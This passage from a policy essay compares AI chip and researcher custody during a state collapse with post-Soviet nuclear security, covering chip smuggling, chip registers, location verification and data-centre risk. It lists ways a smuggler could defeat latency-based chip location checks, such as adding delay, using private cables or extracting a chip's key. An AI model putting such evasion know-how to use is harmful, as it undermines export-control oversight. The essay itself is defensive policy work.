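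Unlike researchers who study uranium theft, Epoch AI has a second way to estimate the total, which in its case is the number of chips smuggled into China. It multiplies the number of sellers that reporters found there by the likely sales of each. The two models roughly agree, but they are not fully independent because some of the same smugglers appear in both. The second model also relies heavily on a 2025 report by CNAS, an American think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

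Trade records are a rougher check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two customs services count goods in transit.

Chip smuggling is far larger, as a share of the total, than the known theft of Soviet uranium. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Even the publicly alleged cases come to more than 1% of the world's total. The uranium-235 that police are known to have recovered came to less than a thousandth of 1% of what the Soviet Union had made.

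Chip smugglers' main advantage over Smirnov is having customers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, where reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, concluded from Chinese government records and other data that universities and research institutes had probably bought restricted chips directly.

AI chips can sell in China for twice the manufacturer's price. In one alleged deal, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Fines may not outweigh such profits. Fortune (2026) reports that the American government fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China. A smuggler who doubled his money and had a one-in-four chance of paying a fine of twice the goods' value would, on average, keep half his profit, so prison is probably the main deterrent.

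### Weak enforcement is not collapse

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly even a working government can act. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American agents visited it with Singaporean police. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chips kept arriving, presumably from other sellers. The government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The bureau that enforces export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

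So custody can fail on a large scale even when courts, police and customs are all working, if nobody checks what happens to the chips after the sale. A government's collapse would presumably make smuggling even easier. But the smuggling cases are a poor guide to how chips would leave a collapsed state, because almost all the smuggled chips left their makers through a sale. In a collapse, an insolvent company might instead sell its data centre to the highest bidder, or an armed group might seize the building.

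Most of the smuggled chips also went to companies and universities that answer to another strong government. The Chinese state can inspect a data centre in its own territory, so these chips are still under a government's control, though not America's. A collapse would be more worrying if chips went to people whom no government could reach. Washington has also allowed some sales. Head Topics reports that it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

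Losing track of AI chips would matter most if governments wanted to stop dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that states should build an "off switch" that relies partly on control of specialised chips. If nobody could account for a collapsing state's large stock of chips, other governments would find it hard to trust that everyone had stopped.

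### Counting chips

Companies and customs services can keep accounts of chips, much as a nuclear plant calculates a material balance. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. A Soviet plant could attribute missing material to waste or inaccurate scales, but those explanations don't apply to chips. Some of the chips may have been in transit or in storage, which would explain part of the gap without any smuggling.

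Another check is whether a buyer has enough electricity to run its chips. American officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the data-centre capacity to run the servers it was buying, according to Engadget. Nvidia replied that an ambitious growth plan in a friendly country was no reason for suspicion. Companies often order chips before they finish a building, but a buyer whose servers need far more power than it will have for years deserves a visit.

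An inspector who visits a company to check its chips needs a list of what should be there, but American export records show what the company has bought over the years, not what it still has. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of chips and their owners, from which officials would pick serial numbers at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each selected chip to an American embassy or consulate. This deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

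*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, urges governments to start tracking existing chips now. It also suggests paying owners of small quantities to move them into large data centres, much as Russia gathered its warheads into fewer stores. These measures would suit a working state much better than a failing one, where embassies close and couriers stop, but anyone who had prepared a register of chips in advance would still know what could go missing.

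### Checking a chip's location

The time a chip takes to reply to a message can also help to prove where it is. Advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key, so a trusted server can send one a message, confirm that the right chip replied, and measure how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A message from a server in Singapore to a chip in China and back takes at least about 20 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China.

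A slow answer proves much less, since a busy network could cause the delay, or a smuggler could add it on purpose to hide the chip's position. He might also use a fast private cable to beat a test that allows for ordinary network delays, although no cable can carry a signal faster than light. He could also take over the trusted server, or extract a chip's key so that another computer can answer for it.

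Engineers have already built a simple version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than 2% of the value of the chips that Megaspeed imported after Nvidia cut it off.

The dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible has been partly political. The industry's trade association called compulsory tracking potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports it, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, with nothing in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Days before Huang testified to Congress in December, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according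 to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that a bill requiring chipmakers to track their advanced chips was by then likely to pass as part of the annual defence law.

In a breakdown, location checks would have a major advantage over guards because the people running them could be in another country. If a stolen chip went back online elsewhere, the company that made it might learn roughly where it was. Police had no comparable way to locate stolen uranium.

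But the checks work only while the chip has power and a network connection. If a country's electricity failed, thousands of chips would stop responding, and nobody abroad could tell whether a data centre had lost power or had been emptied. A thief could also keep the chips offline permanently. That would make them harder to rent out, but he could still use them to run a stolen model. And if the country in trouble were the United States, the company running the checks might be unable to operate.

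### Data centres in war

Wars and blackouts threaten a data centre more than they threatened a uranium store, because a data centre needs far more power. The backup generators that the Americans sent to Russian nuclear sites after 1998 only had to power equipment such as alarms. At the rate used above, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. Running at full power on diesel generators that burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would use about 900,000 litres a day, enough to fill roughly 26 road tankers. A country in disorder could not keep up such deliveries for long.

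An enemy might also attack a data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They recommend building data centres far from cities. Their argument concerns strong rival states, but a civil war could also put data centres at risk.

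An attack that destroyed the chips would end the need to guard them, whereas bombing a uranium store could scatter the material without destroying it. A siege or evacuation would pose a greater custody risk, because the staff would flee and leave the chips intact. Keeping chips at a few large sites makes them easier to watch, but one lost battle could then put a large share of them under someone else's control.

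### The people who build models

People carry the knowledge needed to use the chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that inventing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took no more data or computing power than researchers already had. It took people with the right idea. Eight researchers at Google published the design in 2017. All eight later left the company legally, although at least one returned. A Soviet warhead designer who published his work and joined a foreign competitor would have gone to prison.

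The number of people who know how to build a leading model may be as small as the number of bomb designers who worried Washington in 1992. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model lists about 200 authors, which matches the top of Robert Gallucci's range for the number of people who could direct a whole Soviet weapons programme. The groups are not equivalent, because many of the people DeepSeek listed presumably worked on only one part of the project. Still, the length of the list suggests that a fairly small team can hold most of the knowledge a company needs to build such a model.

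AI researchers are much better off than Soviet physicists were. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and such offers could only have gone to a few people. Still, few employers were competing to hire Russian scientists in 1992. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

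Governments limit where AI researchers can go. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers that year to avoid travelling to America. These limits are looser than Russia's travel law of the 1990s, which could stop people who knew state secrets from leaving the country. Governments might tighten them in a crisis, trying to stop talent from leaving or refusing to admit refugees from a rival country.

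Safety staff can leave an AI company even when it is thriving and paying their wages. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to new products and went to work for Anthropic. The field kept his skills, but OpenAI lost someone who knew its models.

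### Unpaid or hired elsewhere

In 1992 a physicist at Arzamas-16 needed permission to leave the country, and those who might have paid him well for his skills were mostly governments trying to build a bomb. An AI researcher whose company collapsed could apply to companies in several countries that do the same work legally. If a country with AI companies collapsed while the industry elsewhere did well, most of that country's leading AI researchers would probably find new jobs within months.

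That would spread knowledge to competitors, but few researchers would end up working for terrorists or criminals. Russia's experience suggests that even poorly paid weapons scientists rarely went to such employers, and AI researchers would have much better alternatives. The more serious loss would be to the companies they left, which would have fewer people who understood the models still running.

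This optimistic view depends on continued demand for researchers elsewhere. The Western economies that might have hired Soviet scientists were not collapsing in 1992. If the breakdown happened in the United States, or if a global financial crisis caused it, many of the largest AI employers could fail at the same time. Researchers would then be looking for work when few employers were hiring. Demand could also fall if AI systems took over much of the research.

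Some AI researchers would be stuck even in a good job market. Those who had done secret government work might be unable to describe it to an employer or get permission to leave. Others would have families they could not move, or passports that no country would accept. Their situation would be closest to that of the Soviet scientists, and they would probably include some of the people who knew most about military AI.

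### Whom grants would need to reach

Soros's $500 grants worked partly because each was worth more than a year and a half's pay. A donor would have to pay $600,000 to match that for an AI researcher earning $400,000 a year. Grants for 1,000 researchers would cost $600 million, more than two-thirds of what the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) spent on about 76,000 scientists in 17 years. Most of the researchers would have job offers, so the money would often go to people who needed no help. Some would use it to emigrate, as the leaders of the top-ranked Russian teams seem to have done. A grant that kept researchers building more powerful models in a failing state could make things worse.

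Guards, technicians and the engineers who watch a data centre's networks are a better use of the money. They earn less, and many would find it harder to move abroad. Paying 1,000 of them $60,000 each for a year would cost a donor $60 million. They also resemble the people who stole Soviet uranium, such as Smirnov and the servicemen at Andreeva Guba. A network engineer who had gone three months without pay could sell access to a model's weights from his desk.

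The staff who monitor the models are fewer and harder to replace. They test a model for dangerous behaviour, read the records of what AI agents have done, and know which warning signs have turned out to be false alarms. Much of this knowledge is tacit and specific to one model, so it loses much of its value when the person leaves. Other companies want their skills, and a subsistence grant would not keep them. A donor would do better to offer a large bonus, paid only if they were still at work six months later. Replacing even 50 of them during a crisis could be impossible at any price.

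The donor would also need a quick way to identify the right people. The Soros foundation could count published papers, but guards and monitors rarely publish. A loose rule would waste much of the money, as seems to have happened in the Energy Department's programme. One workable rule might be to pay everyone who, on a set date before the announcement, was on a company's list of people with access to its weights or monitoring systems. Nobody could then join the list to get the money.

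The company would have to share that list with the donor, and a thief who obtained it would know exactly whom to bribe. If the donor were a foreign government, the company's own government might well treat the payments as bribes. Russia's security agencies distrusted even the ISTC's civilian grants. Payments to the people guarding a country's most advanced AI would look much more suspicious, so a donor would probably need that government's agreement before the breakdown began.
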